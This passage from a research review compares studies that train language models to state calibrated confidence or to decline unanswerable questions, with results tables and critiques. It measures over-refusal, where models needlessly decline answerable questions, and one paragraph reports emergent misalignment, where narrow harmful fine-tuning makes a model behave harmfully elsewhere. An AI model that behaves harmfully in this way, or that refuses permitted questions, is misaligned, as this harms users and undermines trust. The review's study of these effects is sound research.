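Only the last row measures transfer for both versions, because the four-task version had trained on every other kind of question in the table. On GSM8K, broader training improved the ranking substantially. It also improved the Brier score, but Kadavath and colleagues warn that this score is misleading on GSM8K because the model gets most of the problems wrong and gives them low estimates. The trivia-trained version was mostly underconfident, while the four-task version was overconfident.

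The gain may come more from the training tasks' similarity to the test than from their variety. One of the three added tasks is arithmetic, which the word problems in the test require. Training on trivia and arithmetic alone would show how much the other two tasks contributed, but Kadavath and colleagues don't report that comparison, or one that holds the number of examples constant.

They also tested how P(IK) changes when part of a worked solution appears next to each GSM8K problem. It generally rose as they showed more of the solution, and it rose more consistently in the four-task version. That version also gave lower estimates when the hint led to a wrong answer, although such hints still partly misled it. Its estimates were also lower when the hint belonged to a different problem. An estimate that depended only on the type of question would not have changed, so the broader training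 seems to have produced one that uses more of the prompt.

Narrow training can fail badly, as the LAMBADA row shows. The trivia-trained estimate was low on nearly every passage, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always estimating 0.5. Training on LAMBADA itself removed the problem.

### R-Tuning with five data sets

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their R-Tuning experiments that refusal is a "meta-skill" and that training on several tasks strengthens it. They ran single-task experiments on ParaRel and MMLU, and a multi-task experiment on a mix of five datasets (ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA, WiCE and FEVER). In the last two, the task is to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The unseen test for the multi-task experiment was the question-answering part of HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, where each question comes with a short text containing relevant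 facts.

| Model | R-Tuning on HaluEval | Ordinary fine-tuning on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 73.9 | 72.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 80.4 | 75.7 |

The scores are average precision in percent. R-Tuning scored higher at all three sizes, by 2.4 points on average. Both columns come from models trained on the same five data sets, so the difference between them measures the effect of adding "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to the answers, not the effect of variety. To measure variety, Zhang and colleagues would also have had to test a model trained only on ParaRel on HaluEval. Their single-task R-Tuning models had beaten ordinary fine-tuning by 3.6 points on average on unseen topics, so the advantage of the labels didn't grow with a broader training set, though the two tests use different questions.

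The multi-task models also trained on more data. Their 31,493 examples were roughly six times the 5,575 used for the single-task ParaRel models and thirteen times the 2,448 used for the single-task MMLU models.

HaluEval is also close to the training mixture. Three of the five training sets, with about 75 percent of the examples, supply a text to consult, as HaluEval does. HotpotQA and HaluEval also both include questions that compare two things, such as which of two magazines was started first (HotpotQA) or which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles (HaluEval). MMLU supplied only 8 percent of the mixture, and the labels did harm there. LLaMA-7B scored 54.2 on MMLU with R-Tuning and 63.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, although R-Tuning had been slightly ahead when MMLU was the only training source. Across the five sets and three models, R-Tuning lost six of 15 comparisons. A mixture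 can therefore weaken the behavior on a subject that it covers thinly, and an average over data sets hides this.

### A calibrator trained on seven data sets

More recent evidence for variety comes from AI agents, language models that work through a task in steps and can use tools such as web search. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) estimated whether an agent's final answer was right by fitting a small separate calibrator to records of the agent's work. They left the answering model unchanged, so their results don't show what an answering model would learn from varied data.

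The calibrator uses the probabilities that the language model assigned to the words it wrote at each step. It condenses them into 48 numbers that describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, what it looks like at the beginning and end, and how long the work took. It then computes

confidence = σ(w·x + b)

where x holds the 48 numbers and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets only the 48 weights in w and the constant b. A reduced version drops the features that contribute little.

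Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained a calibrator on about 3,450 agent runs pooled from seven question sets. Three test factual knowledge (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), and four test reasoning or expert knowledge (GPQA, MATH500, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE). They tested the calibrator on GAIA, whose 165 tasks often require long plans and several tools. They also trained calibrators on GAIA itself and on one domain at a time.

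| Calibrator tested on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the knowledge domain | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
| Trained in the reasoning domain | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| Trained on GAIA, all features | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.620 |
| Trained on GAIA, reduced | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| Trained on seven other sets, all features | 0.128 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| Trained on seven other sets, reduced | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

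The pooled calibrator had the lowest ECE without training on any GAIA task, and it did better than the single-domain calibrators on all three measures. This is the clearest sign in these studies that breadth helps on a new task. But the reduced calibrator trained on GAIA had the better Brier score and AUROC. Always reporting 50 percent would give a Brier score of exactly 0.25, whatever the agent's accuracy, so the pooled calibrators' scores of 0.245 and 0.250 are hardly an improvement.

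The ECE differences are also small for a test of 165 tasks. If the tasks are split into ten equal groups, random variation alone would give a perfectly calibrated predictor an ECE of nearly 0.1. Because cross-validation sets aside a fifth of the tasks for testing, the calibrator trained on GAIA learned from about 130 runs at a time, while the pooled calibrator learned from about 26 times as many.

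Training on a mixture of datasets might correct errors that appear when a calibrator is trained on only one. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA had a lower ECE on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself (0.070 against 0.082), but did far worse on GPQA's graduate-level science questions (0.304 against 0.102). A calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro ranked HLE answers as well as one trained on HLE (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), but its confidence was about 50 points off (ECE 0.504 against 0.031). Agents answer few HLE questions correctly, and a calibrator fitted to an easier exam probably overestimates their accuracy by a wide margin. Pooling easy and hard sets would reduce this overestimate, even if the variety of subjects had no effect.

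### Trained on mathematics, tested on trivia

Training on one subject can be enough for part of the behavior to transfer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, researchers from ByteDance Seed, Carnegie Mellon University and Fudan University trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, only on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model writes out its reasoning, then an answer and a confidence p.

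Their reward comes from imagining users with different tolerance for error. A user with threshold t wants an answer only when p is at least t. An accepted answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and abstaining earns 2t − 1, which is more for users who demand more certainty. Averaging over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives the same reward that Damani and colleagues use:

- p + (p − p²) = 2p − p² for a right answer
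- −p + (p − p²) = −p² for a wrong answer

The researchers also tried the more direct method of naming a threshold in each prompt, but the model's refusals barely responded to it.

They then tested the model on SimpleQA, whose hard factual questions have little in common with mathematics. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on how researchers group the answers.

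| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to state confidence | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.341 |
| Qwen3 4B, confidence from the critic | 3.1% | 0.734 | 0.665 | 0.525 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.556 | 0.451 | 0.436 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.098 | 0.178 |

Training on mathematics nearly halved the model's calibration error and made its confidence a much better predictor of which answers were right. The researchers conclude that calibration is a skill a model can learn independently of factual knowledge, and they note that the small model's calibration error is close to that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

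The result is weaker in absolute terms. A model that is right 5.8 percent of the time could get a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.055 by always stating 6 percent confidence. The trained model's Brier score is 0.341, and its calibration error implies an average confidence of around 50 percent on questions it almost never gets right. If it abstained whenever its confidence fell below 50 percent, it would choose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a model that always abstained.

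The SimpleQA results also lack a control model trained on the same problems with a plain right-or-wrong reward. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, training with the plain reward raised AUROC from 0.787 to 0.877, even though that reward doesn't depend on confidence, and the confidence reward raised it to 0.955. Some of the improvement on SimpleQA may likewise come from mathematics training in general.

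The weaker variant takes its confidence from the critic, a second network that learns during reinforcement learning to predict the reward. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the critic had a calibration error of 0.061, compared with 0.177 for the model's written confidence. On SimpleQA, the critic's error was higher, at 0.665 compared with 0.459. The critic's AUROC was slightly higher there, but the model it came from answered half as many questions correctly, so the two AUROC figures describe different sets of answers. The estimator with the best calibration on the training subject worsened the most on a new subject. Yax and colleagues found a similar pattern when models learned to track accuracy on familiar topics.

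### Trained on dates, tested elsewhere

Reinforcement learning on a single domain had the opposite effect when the reward was different. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. Each question comes with a long document, and some questions have no answer. For example, the question of who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967 has no answer because she had divorced in 1965. The model should reply "No Answer" to such questions.

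Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on these questions using ordinary supervised learning. They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, after first training it on a few thousand worked solutions from a stronger model. They tested both kinds of model on versions of HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), MMLU and SQuAD that include unanswerable questions. Each cell shows how many unanswerable questions the model declined, followed by how many answerable ones it declined.

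| Model and training on TimeQA-Easy | HellaSwag (240 unanswerable) | MMLU (240 unanswerable) | SQuAD (1,531 unanswerable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 36 / 267 | 18 / 103 | 1,266 / 1,047 |
| 1.5B, supervised | 43 / 161 | 28 / 133 | 1,052 / 665 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 5 / 1 | 8 / 1 | 11 / 4 |
| 7B, none | 7 / 44 | 17 / 60 | 193 / 19 |
| 7B, supervised | 33 / 134 | 42 / 92 | 1,062 / 330 |

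After supervised training on TimeQA-Easy, the models answered more than 80 percent of the unanswerable questions in HellaSwag and MMLU. On SQuAD, however, the larger model went from declining 13 percent of the unanswerable questions to declining 69 percent. SQuAD also tests whether a text contains the answer, so the topic changed but the task stayed almost the same. Zhou and colleagues describe the gains as consistent for both model sizes, but the smaller model declined fewer unanswerable SQuAD questions than before training. It became more selective only because its mistaken refusals fell even more.

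After reinforcement learning, the small model declined only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions, down from 1,266. The reward may explain the drop. A correct "No Answer" earns 1, a fully correct answer earns 2, and an answer that shares words with the reference earns partial credit. Needless refusals and answers to unanswerable questions earn 0. In TimeQA-Easy, 12.4 percent of the questions are unanswerable. A model that can't identify them earns 0.124 on average by declining, and 2 × 0.876 × a by answering, where a is its chance of answering an answerable question correctly. Answering therefore earns more once a exceeds about 7 percent. When Zhou and colleagues increased the unanswerable share to half, which raises the break-even point to 50 percent, the model declined everything.

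They also tested transfer between the Easy and Hard halves of TimeQA. Easy questions mention explicit dates, and Hard ones use vaguer expressions such as "early 1980s". The table gives the percentage of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers that exactly match the reference.

| Trained on | Supervised: Easy test / Hard test | Reinforcement learning: Easy test / Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.8 / 2.7 | 42.7 / 29.8 |
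| Hard | 4.0 / 4.0 | 27.9 / 26.7 |

With supervised training, the model trained on Hard questions did better on both tests, but with reinforcement learning, the model trained on Easy questions did better on both. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model this small rarely succeeds on the Hard questions and therefore gets little useful reward from them.

Both halves of the pattern are uncertain. The untrained model scored 8.1 percent on Easy and 10.4 on Hard, so supervised training had made both of the compared models worse at exact answers. The reinforcement learning results in the table come from a reward that counts only word overlap. When the reward also counted exact matches, training on Hard questions gave 35.8 percent on the Hard test, above the 29.8 percent from Easy training. Exact matching also scores answers and refusals together, so these figures are little help in judging abstention.

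### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that they can't show why mathematics training transferred and TimeQA training mostly didn't.

| Training | Size of the trained model | Does reasoning come before the confidence or refusal? | Training signal | Measure on new material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK), trivia or four tasks | 52 billion parameters | no | share of sampled answers that are right | AUROC, Brier score |
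| R-Tuning, five sets | 3 to 13 billion | no, only a short answer | "sure" or "unsure" after the reference answer | average precision |
| Agent calibrator, seven sets | 49 numbers | yes, the agent has finished its work | success or failure | ECE, Brier score, AUROC |
| Mathematics, reinforcement learning | 4 billion | yes | 2p − p² if right, −p² if wrong | AUROC, calibration error |
| TimeQA, supervised | 1.5 and 7 billion | no | the answer or "No Answer" | number of refusals |
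| TimeQA, reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | yes | up to 2 for an answer, 1 for a correct refusal, 0 for an error | number of refusals |

The difference in rewards is the most plausible explanation, but this is an inference, because nobody has tested the possible explanations against each other. Both reinforcement learning experiments used a small model, a single domain and written reasoning, yet one model became less overconfident on new questions and the other nearly stopped declining to answer them. The mathematics reward subtracts up to one point for a confident error, while the TimeQA reward subtracts nothing.

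Written reasoning can't explain that contrast, since both models reasoned first. But it may help explain why mathematics training transferred better than supervised refusal training often does. In any subject, reasoning that reaches a contradiction or ends in a guess is a sign that the answer may be wrong, and a model can learn to lower its confidence when it sees one. A model that must decide before writing anything can base its decision only on the question.

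Model size could explain some of the failure on TimeQA. Kadavath and colleagues found that AUROC on new tasks generally rose with model size, and R-Tuning's largest gain on HaluEval came from its largest model. Zhou and colleagues list their study's limit of 7 billion parameters as a weakness. But a 4-billion-parameter model showed partial transfer from mathematics, so size alone is unlikely to be the cause.

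The conflict probably looks larger than it is because the studies use different measures. The mathematics study scores the model's stated confidence, which can improve a great deal while remaining much too high to trigger a refusal. Zhou and colleagues count refusals, which would miss any improvement in how well the model's probabilities separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The models also learned different reasons for doubt, since one had to judge whether its own solution was right and the other whether a document contained an answer.

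### More topics or more examples

None of the five studies varies the number of topics while holding the number of examples fixed. Kadavath and colleagues add tasks but don't report controlling for the number of examples. R-Tuning's mixed training set is six or thirteen times the size of its single-task sets, and the agent calibrator's pooled set is about seven times the size of any one of its sources. The combined training set of Steyvers and colleagues varies the confidence task rather than the topic.

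Kapoor and colleagues instead varied the number of examples within one mixture, and their gains became small after about 5,000. If that holds elsewhere, the number of examples in R-Tuning's set of 31,493 would have added little by itself, and any benefit would have to come from their content. The agent calibrator's sources have only about 500 runs each, so size could still matter there. The point at which gains become small may also differ between a single subject and a mixture.

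Where broader training helped, much of the benefit seems to come from correcting the overall level of confidence. Confidence estimates trained on trivia were too low across LAMBADA. The calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro was off by about 50 points on HLE, but it ranked HLE answers as well as a calibrator trained on HLE. On GAIA, pooling domains cut ECE by more than half compared with training on one domain, but raised AUROC only from 0.62 to between 0.64 and 0.65. The main exception is GSM8K, where ranking improved, though arithmetic in the training mixture may account for part of the improvement. Easy and hard questions from one subject might correct the level of confidence as well as questions from many subjects, but none of these studies compared the two.

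## Variety of answer formats, confidence tasks and reasons to abstain

A training set on one subject can still vary in answer format, confidence task and reasons to abstain. The answers may be letters, numbers or short phrases. The model may have to state its confidence as a number or pick the question it is surer of. It may learn to decline because it lacks a fact or because the question has no answer. Steyvers and colleagues changed the subject and the confidence task separately in the same two models, so the effects of the two changes can be compared directly.

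### Stating a number or choosing a question

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks. In the number task, the model answers a question and then writes a confidence between 0 and 1. In the choice task, it sees two questions, names the one it is more confident of answering correctly, and then answers both. In principle, a model that learns the number task should also be able to do the choice task, since it can rate its confidence on each question and pick the one with the higher rating.

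The targets for both tasks come from ten sampled answers to each question. In the number task, the confidence target is the agreement among those answers converted to measured accuracy, so agreement of 0.8 on MMLU-Pro exam questions might become a target of 0.35. In the choice task, the target is the question with the higher agreement, and reference answers are not used.

For the number task, the researchers trained the models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, 2,000 GSM8K word problems with whole-number answers, and 800 TriviaQA questions with short free-text answers. For the choice task, they drew 2,000 pairs of questions from each set. They tested the models on held-out questions from these sets and on three new data sets: TruthfulQA, which contrasts a true answer with a common misconception; MetaMedQA, which describes clinical cases; and LegalBench, which tests legal reasoning.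 The new questions are all multiple choice, a format already used in training, and MMLU-Pro already covers law and health, so the shift in subject is moderate.

The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence worked before training, after training on the number task alone, and after training on both tasks.

| Test questions | AUROC: before / number task / both tasks | ECE: before / number task / both tasks |
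|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 / 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.04 / 0.03 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 / 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.06 / 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.41 / 0.08 / 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.67 / 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.18 / 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 0.71 / 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.23 / 0.18 / 0.15 |
| LegalBench (new) | 0.58 / 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.20 / 0.15 |

The number task cut ECE by 0.57 on average and raised AUROC by 0.17 within the training subjects, but it cut ECE by only 0.03 and raised AUROC by 0.05 on the new subjects. The difference in ECE overstates how much of the benefit failed to transfer. The researchers had filtered both the training and test questions, removing many on which all ten samples agreed, and this lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on trivia from 84 to 56 percent. The untrained model was confident about nearly everything, so it started with a very high ECE on these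 harder questions. It was right 58 to 81 percent of the time on the new sets, so there was much less error to remove.

On TruthfulQA, ECE got worse in both models, from 0.10 to 0.18 in GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.08 to 0.18 in Llama. Low confidence targets may have made the models underconfident, as happened to the model of Lin and colleagues in 2022, because both answered about 80 percent of TruthfulQA correctly but had trained on questions they got right much less often. But TruthfulQA also contains many misconceptions that a model may repeat in all ten samples, and training on agreement among samples could have made the models overconfident about those. ECE alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

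The graded answers only set the scale of the targets. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to report raw agreement instead, its AUROC on the training subjects barely changed, but its ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40. They also found that adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each target made no measurable difference to either score, although the trained model used 81 distinct confidence values on TriviaQA with noise and 12 without it.

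### One data set or three

Models trained on all three data sets at once scored about as well on each set as they did after training on that set alone. Whether the mixture helps with unfamiliar subjects depends on the task. When GPT-4.1-mini was trained on the number task with one data set and tested on the other two, its AUROC rose by 0.05 on average. Combined training produced the same gain on the three new sets.

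The choice task gave a different result. Its score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the question with the higher agreement. After training on one data set, GPT-4.1-mini gained less than 0.01 on the other two, while combined training raised its score by 0.07 on the new sets. For Llama, the gains were 0.01 and 0.13.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude from the choice task that transfer across domains improves when the training set spans several domains. The evidence is indirect, because they don't report how the models trained on a single data set performed on the medical, legal and truthfulness questions. The combined set also had three times as many pairs as any single set. The choice of data set also matters. Training on trivia alone left GPT-4.1-mini with an ECE of 0.38 on GSM8K, compared with 0.16 after training on MMLU-Pro, and cut its GSM8K accuracy from 21 to 6 percent.

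### A new subject or a new task

The next table averages the published changes in ranking over the three data sets in each group, for models trained on all three. Each column shows results for one test task. In the last two rows, the models had trained only on the other task.

| What is new in the test | GPT-4.1-mini, number | GPT-4.1-mini, choice | Llama, number | Llama, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
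| Only the questions | +0.17 | +0.11 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| The subject | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| The confidence task | +0.04 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On a new subject, the models kept between 30 and 86 percent of the gain. On a new task, GPT-4.1-mini kept about a quarter or less and Llama kept nothing. The two losses were about equal only for GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence. Calibration didn't improve at all after choice training, which is unsurprising because that training contains no confidence values. The failure of ranking is more surprising, and Steyvers and colleagues conclude from it that the models learn rating and choosing as separate routines.

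GPT-4.1-mini did better on each task after training on both than after training on that task alone. On the new subjects, its AUROC was 0.03 higher and its ECE 0.04 lower than after number training alone, and its choice score was 0.73, compared with 0.67 after choice training alone. About two-thirds of the gain in choice score came from LegalBench. Joint training improved Llama's stated confidence by similar amounts, but its choice score was 0.66, compared with 0.69 after choice training alone. Llama still scored higher than it did untrained (0.57), and joint training improved both tasks over no training in both models.

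The joint training set reuses the same source questions, so the gain can't come from new topics. It could come from more training, because the joint set has more than twice as many examples as the number task alone. A control with extra examples of a single task would show how much the second task contributes.

### The same judgment in other words

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, changed how a model words its confidence and left the judgment itself alone. Their method also needs no confidence target. Ordinary fine-tuning on a target such as "30" counts "31" and "95" as equally wrong, because each is simply a different token. Li and colleagues instead have the model write an answer followed by "Confidence:", and read off the probability qᵢ it gives to each number i from 0 to N, where N is 100 for a percentage. The loss, which they call the tokenized Brier score, is

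loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confidence far from the outcome costs more than one close to it.

Like the ordinary Brier score, this loss rewards an honest confidence. If the model's answer is right with probability η, the average loss from stating confidence p is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the model minimizes its loss by putting all its probability on the number nearest to η. One graded answer per question is enough, and Li and colleagues reached good performance with 2,000 examples.

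Three models trained on HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions were tested on GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps) and TruthfulQA. The table averages results over the four unseen datasets, and each cell lists the untrained model first. In the last column, the model states its confidence as high, medium or low.

| Model | ECE, numbers | AUROC, numbers | AUROC, high/medium/low |
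|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.61 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.64 |

All three models improved on average, but not on every dataset. Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA stayed at chance. The proof describes the lowest possible loss, which real training may not reach. Even on HotpotQA, the training source, Qwen's ECE was still 0.42 after training.

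Switching from numbers to words lowered AUROC by 0.01 to 0.07. This test is easy because the prompt defines "high" as 66 to 100 percent and gives similar ranges for the other two words. In a harder version, the researchers asked Llama only to express its uncertainty, and GPT-4o converted phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" into percentages. Averaged over all five sets, AUROC was 0.68, about the same as with numbers (0.67) and above the untrained model's 0.62. ECE was 0.15, compared with 0.11 with numbers and 0.19 for the untrained model.

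These results are compatible with the failure to transfer between rating and choosing. A model that words its confidence differently is still judging an answer it has just written, whereas in the choice task it must judge two questions before answering either. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this order by asking Llama for its confidence before its answer. Its average AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.64 and its ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.18, though both remained better than the untrained model's scores in the same order. Having no answer to judge may therefore explain part of the failure to transfer, but probably not all of it.

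They also trained Llama on GSM8K in place of HotpotQA. The model trained on Wikipedia questions ranked GSM8K answers as well as the one trained on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.70 for each. But the mathematics-trained model ranked trivia answers no better than the untrained model (0.60 for each). Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the ranking of SimpleQA answers in the ByteDance experiment, but there the model wrote out its reasoning first.

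### Four reasons to decline

A refusal can be right for different reasons, and the reason affects what a training example teaches.

| Reason | Example | Does the label depend on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Where was the little-known composer born? | Yes |
| The question rests on a false premise | Which fruit comes from an apple tree, a banana or an orange? | No |
| Information is missing | How much faster does the new varnish dry? (The problem gives no drying times.) | No |
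| Nobody knows the answer | Questions about the future or without scientific consensus | No |

A refusal label on the composer question applies to only one model, but the apple tree question is faulty for every model, so they can all share its label. Agreement among samples is also less useful for the apple tree question, because a model may correct the question and answer "apple" every time. The best response differs too, since a model can ask the user for a missing drying time, but asking for the composer's birthplace would be pointless.

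### Abstain-R1

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to decline faulty questions and explain the fault. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 examples from 12 question sets, which covered false premises, missing information and questions nobody can answer. The subjects ranged from mathematics and medicine to social bias. About half the questions were answerable, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the reasoning and responses. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems only. These problems come in answerable and unanswerable pairs, and about 30 percent of those used in training were unanswerable.

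For an answerable problem, the model earns 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". For an unanswerable one, it earns 0.3 for declining and a further 0.7 if a small verifier model judges that its explanation matches the reference. A model that solves 70 percent of answerable problems should therefore decline only if it puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable above 63 percent, or above 85 percent if its explanation would be wrong. The reward also discourages abstaining for lack of knowledge, because a model that recognizes a problem as answerable but can't solve it gets 0 for a wrong guess and −1 for admitting it doesn't know.

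Liang and colleagues tested the model on held-out questions from the same sources (Abstain-Test) and on two benchmarks it had never seen. One of these, Abstain-QA, has three parts: PopQA (facts about well-known and obscure entities), MMLU, and questions on Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition. The table gives the percentage of questions the model declined before and after training.

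| Test set | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9 → 68 | 19 → 20 |
| PopQA | 36 → 61 | 9 → 12 |
| MMLU | 15 → 15 | 5 → 3 |
| Carnatic music | 40 → 46 | 35 → 39 |
| SelfAware | 82 → 91 | not reported |

On familiar kinds of questions, the model became far better at choosing which ones to decline, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49 to 57 percent. Transfer to new benchmarks was uneven. The model became much better at choosing which questions to decline on PopQA and hardly changed on MMLU. On Carnatic music, it declined slightly more questions whether or not they were answerable. The gain on SelfAware is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model declined answerable questions.

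The penalty for needless refusals reduced them in mathematics. With the penalty, the model declined 20 percent of the answerable questions in Abstain-Test, compared with 36 percent without it. On answerable mathematics problems alone, the fully trained model declined only 0.4 percent. But on world-knowledge questions, needless refusals rose from 22 to 39 percent and correct answers fell from 43 to 37 percent, so the improvement in mathematics did not carry over.

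### Does one reason carry over to another?

Liang and colleagues did not train on one reason to abstain and test on another. Their closest experiment skipped the supervised stage and trained only on the mathematics pairs. The resulting model declined 65 percent of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test. The published rates for each subject imply that about a third of those questions are mathematics. Even if the model declined all of these, it must have declined at least 48 percent of the rest, compared with 11 percent before training. By the same reasoning, it declined at most 19 percent of the answerable questions outside mathematics, compared with 26 percent before.

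Refusals learned from faulty mathematics problems spread to faulty questions on other subjects, but the explanations did not, since this version explained the fault correctly on only 8.5 percent of unanswerable questions. It is unclear whether refusals also spread from one reason for refusing to another, because Abstain-Test contains many non-mathematical questions that lack information, as many of the mathematics problems do, and these could account for most of the increase in refusals.

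Evidence is mixed on transfer in the opposite direction, from missing facts to faulty questions. The NAVER team's model, trained on facts it didn't know, flagged unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones on RefuNQ but less often on SelfAware. A developer who wants a model to decline for several reasons therefore has no good basis for leaving any of them out of the training set.

### Whether a change of task hurts more than a change of topic

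In three of four comparisons by Steyvers and colleagues, a new confidence task hurt ranking more than a new subject did. The refusal experiments on TimeQA fit this pattern, since supervised training of the larger model transferred better to SQuAD, which shares TimeQA's task, than to HellaSwag and MMLU, which don't.

Changes in answer format seem to matter less. Kapoor and colleagues lost little performance when they moved a fine-tuned judge from multiple choice to open answers, the harder direction, and EliCal kept its lead on MMLU, where both the subject and the answer format differed from training. A developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from adding a second confidence task than a fourth answer format, if users will ask for both kinds of confidence judgment.

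However, changes of task and changes of topic have no common scale. Moving from an exam that includes law to a legal benchmark changes the topic only slightly, while moving from rating an answer to choosing between unanswered questions changes the task a lot. Larger changes of topic can be just as damaging. Kale's confidence predictors were worse calibrated than a constant prediction of 50 percent when transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

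Research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful responses in one narrow setting makes a model behave harmfully elsewhere, offers a parallel but not evidence about abstention. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), trained on harmful responses from one of the twelve combinations at a time, and tested on all twelve. Harmful behavior spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject, and the same was true with artificial data in which they controlled how similar the tasks and subjects were. But their tasks are kinds of request, not kinds of confidence judgment. Task also mattered much less when undoing the harmful behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless responses from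 almost any one combination brought it close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

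## Share of refusals, spread of confidence values and ordinary instruction data

Two training sets can cover the same subjects, formats and reasons to abstain but differ in other choices their designers make: how many examples are refusals, how widely the confidence targets range between 0 and 100 percent, and how much ordinary instruction data to include.

### How many unanswerable problems

In most supervised refusal sets, the share of refusals depends on how often the model is wrong. The correctness labels of Tjandra and colleagues, for example, turn about 71 percent of a SQuAD training set into refusals. Zhu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to conflicting labels, but such a high share of refusals could also contribute. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions lets researchers set the share directly.

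Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did this with mathematics. They started from about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of them so that they can no longer be answered. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is given. The rewritten version leaves out where the integers start, so many answers fit. They call the rewritten problems Synthetic Unanswerable Math. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 87 percent of o3-mini's changes correct, so about one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems may still have an answer or be otherwise faulty.

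Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The model scored 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Standard training used only answerable problems, so "I don't know" always scored 0. Standard training reduced the refusal rate of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, from 30 to 8 percent. Refusals also fell in the other three models.

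Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined after standard training and after training with this mixture.

| Test set | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Unanswerable Math, held out | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 75 | 0 → 1 |
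| UMWP | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 79 | 0 → 4 |
| SelfAware (factual questions) | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 1 → 70 | 16 → 35 |

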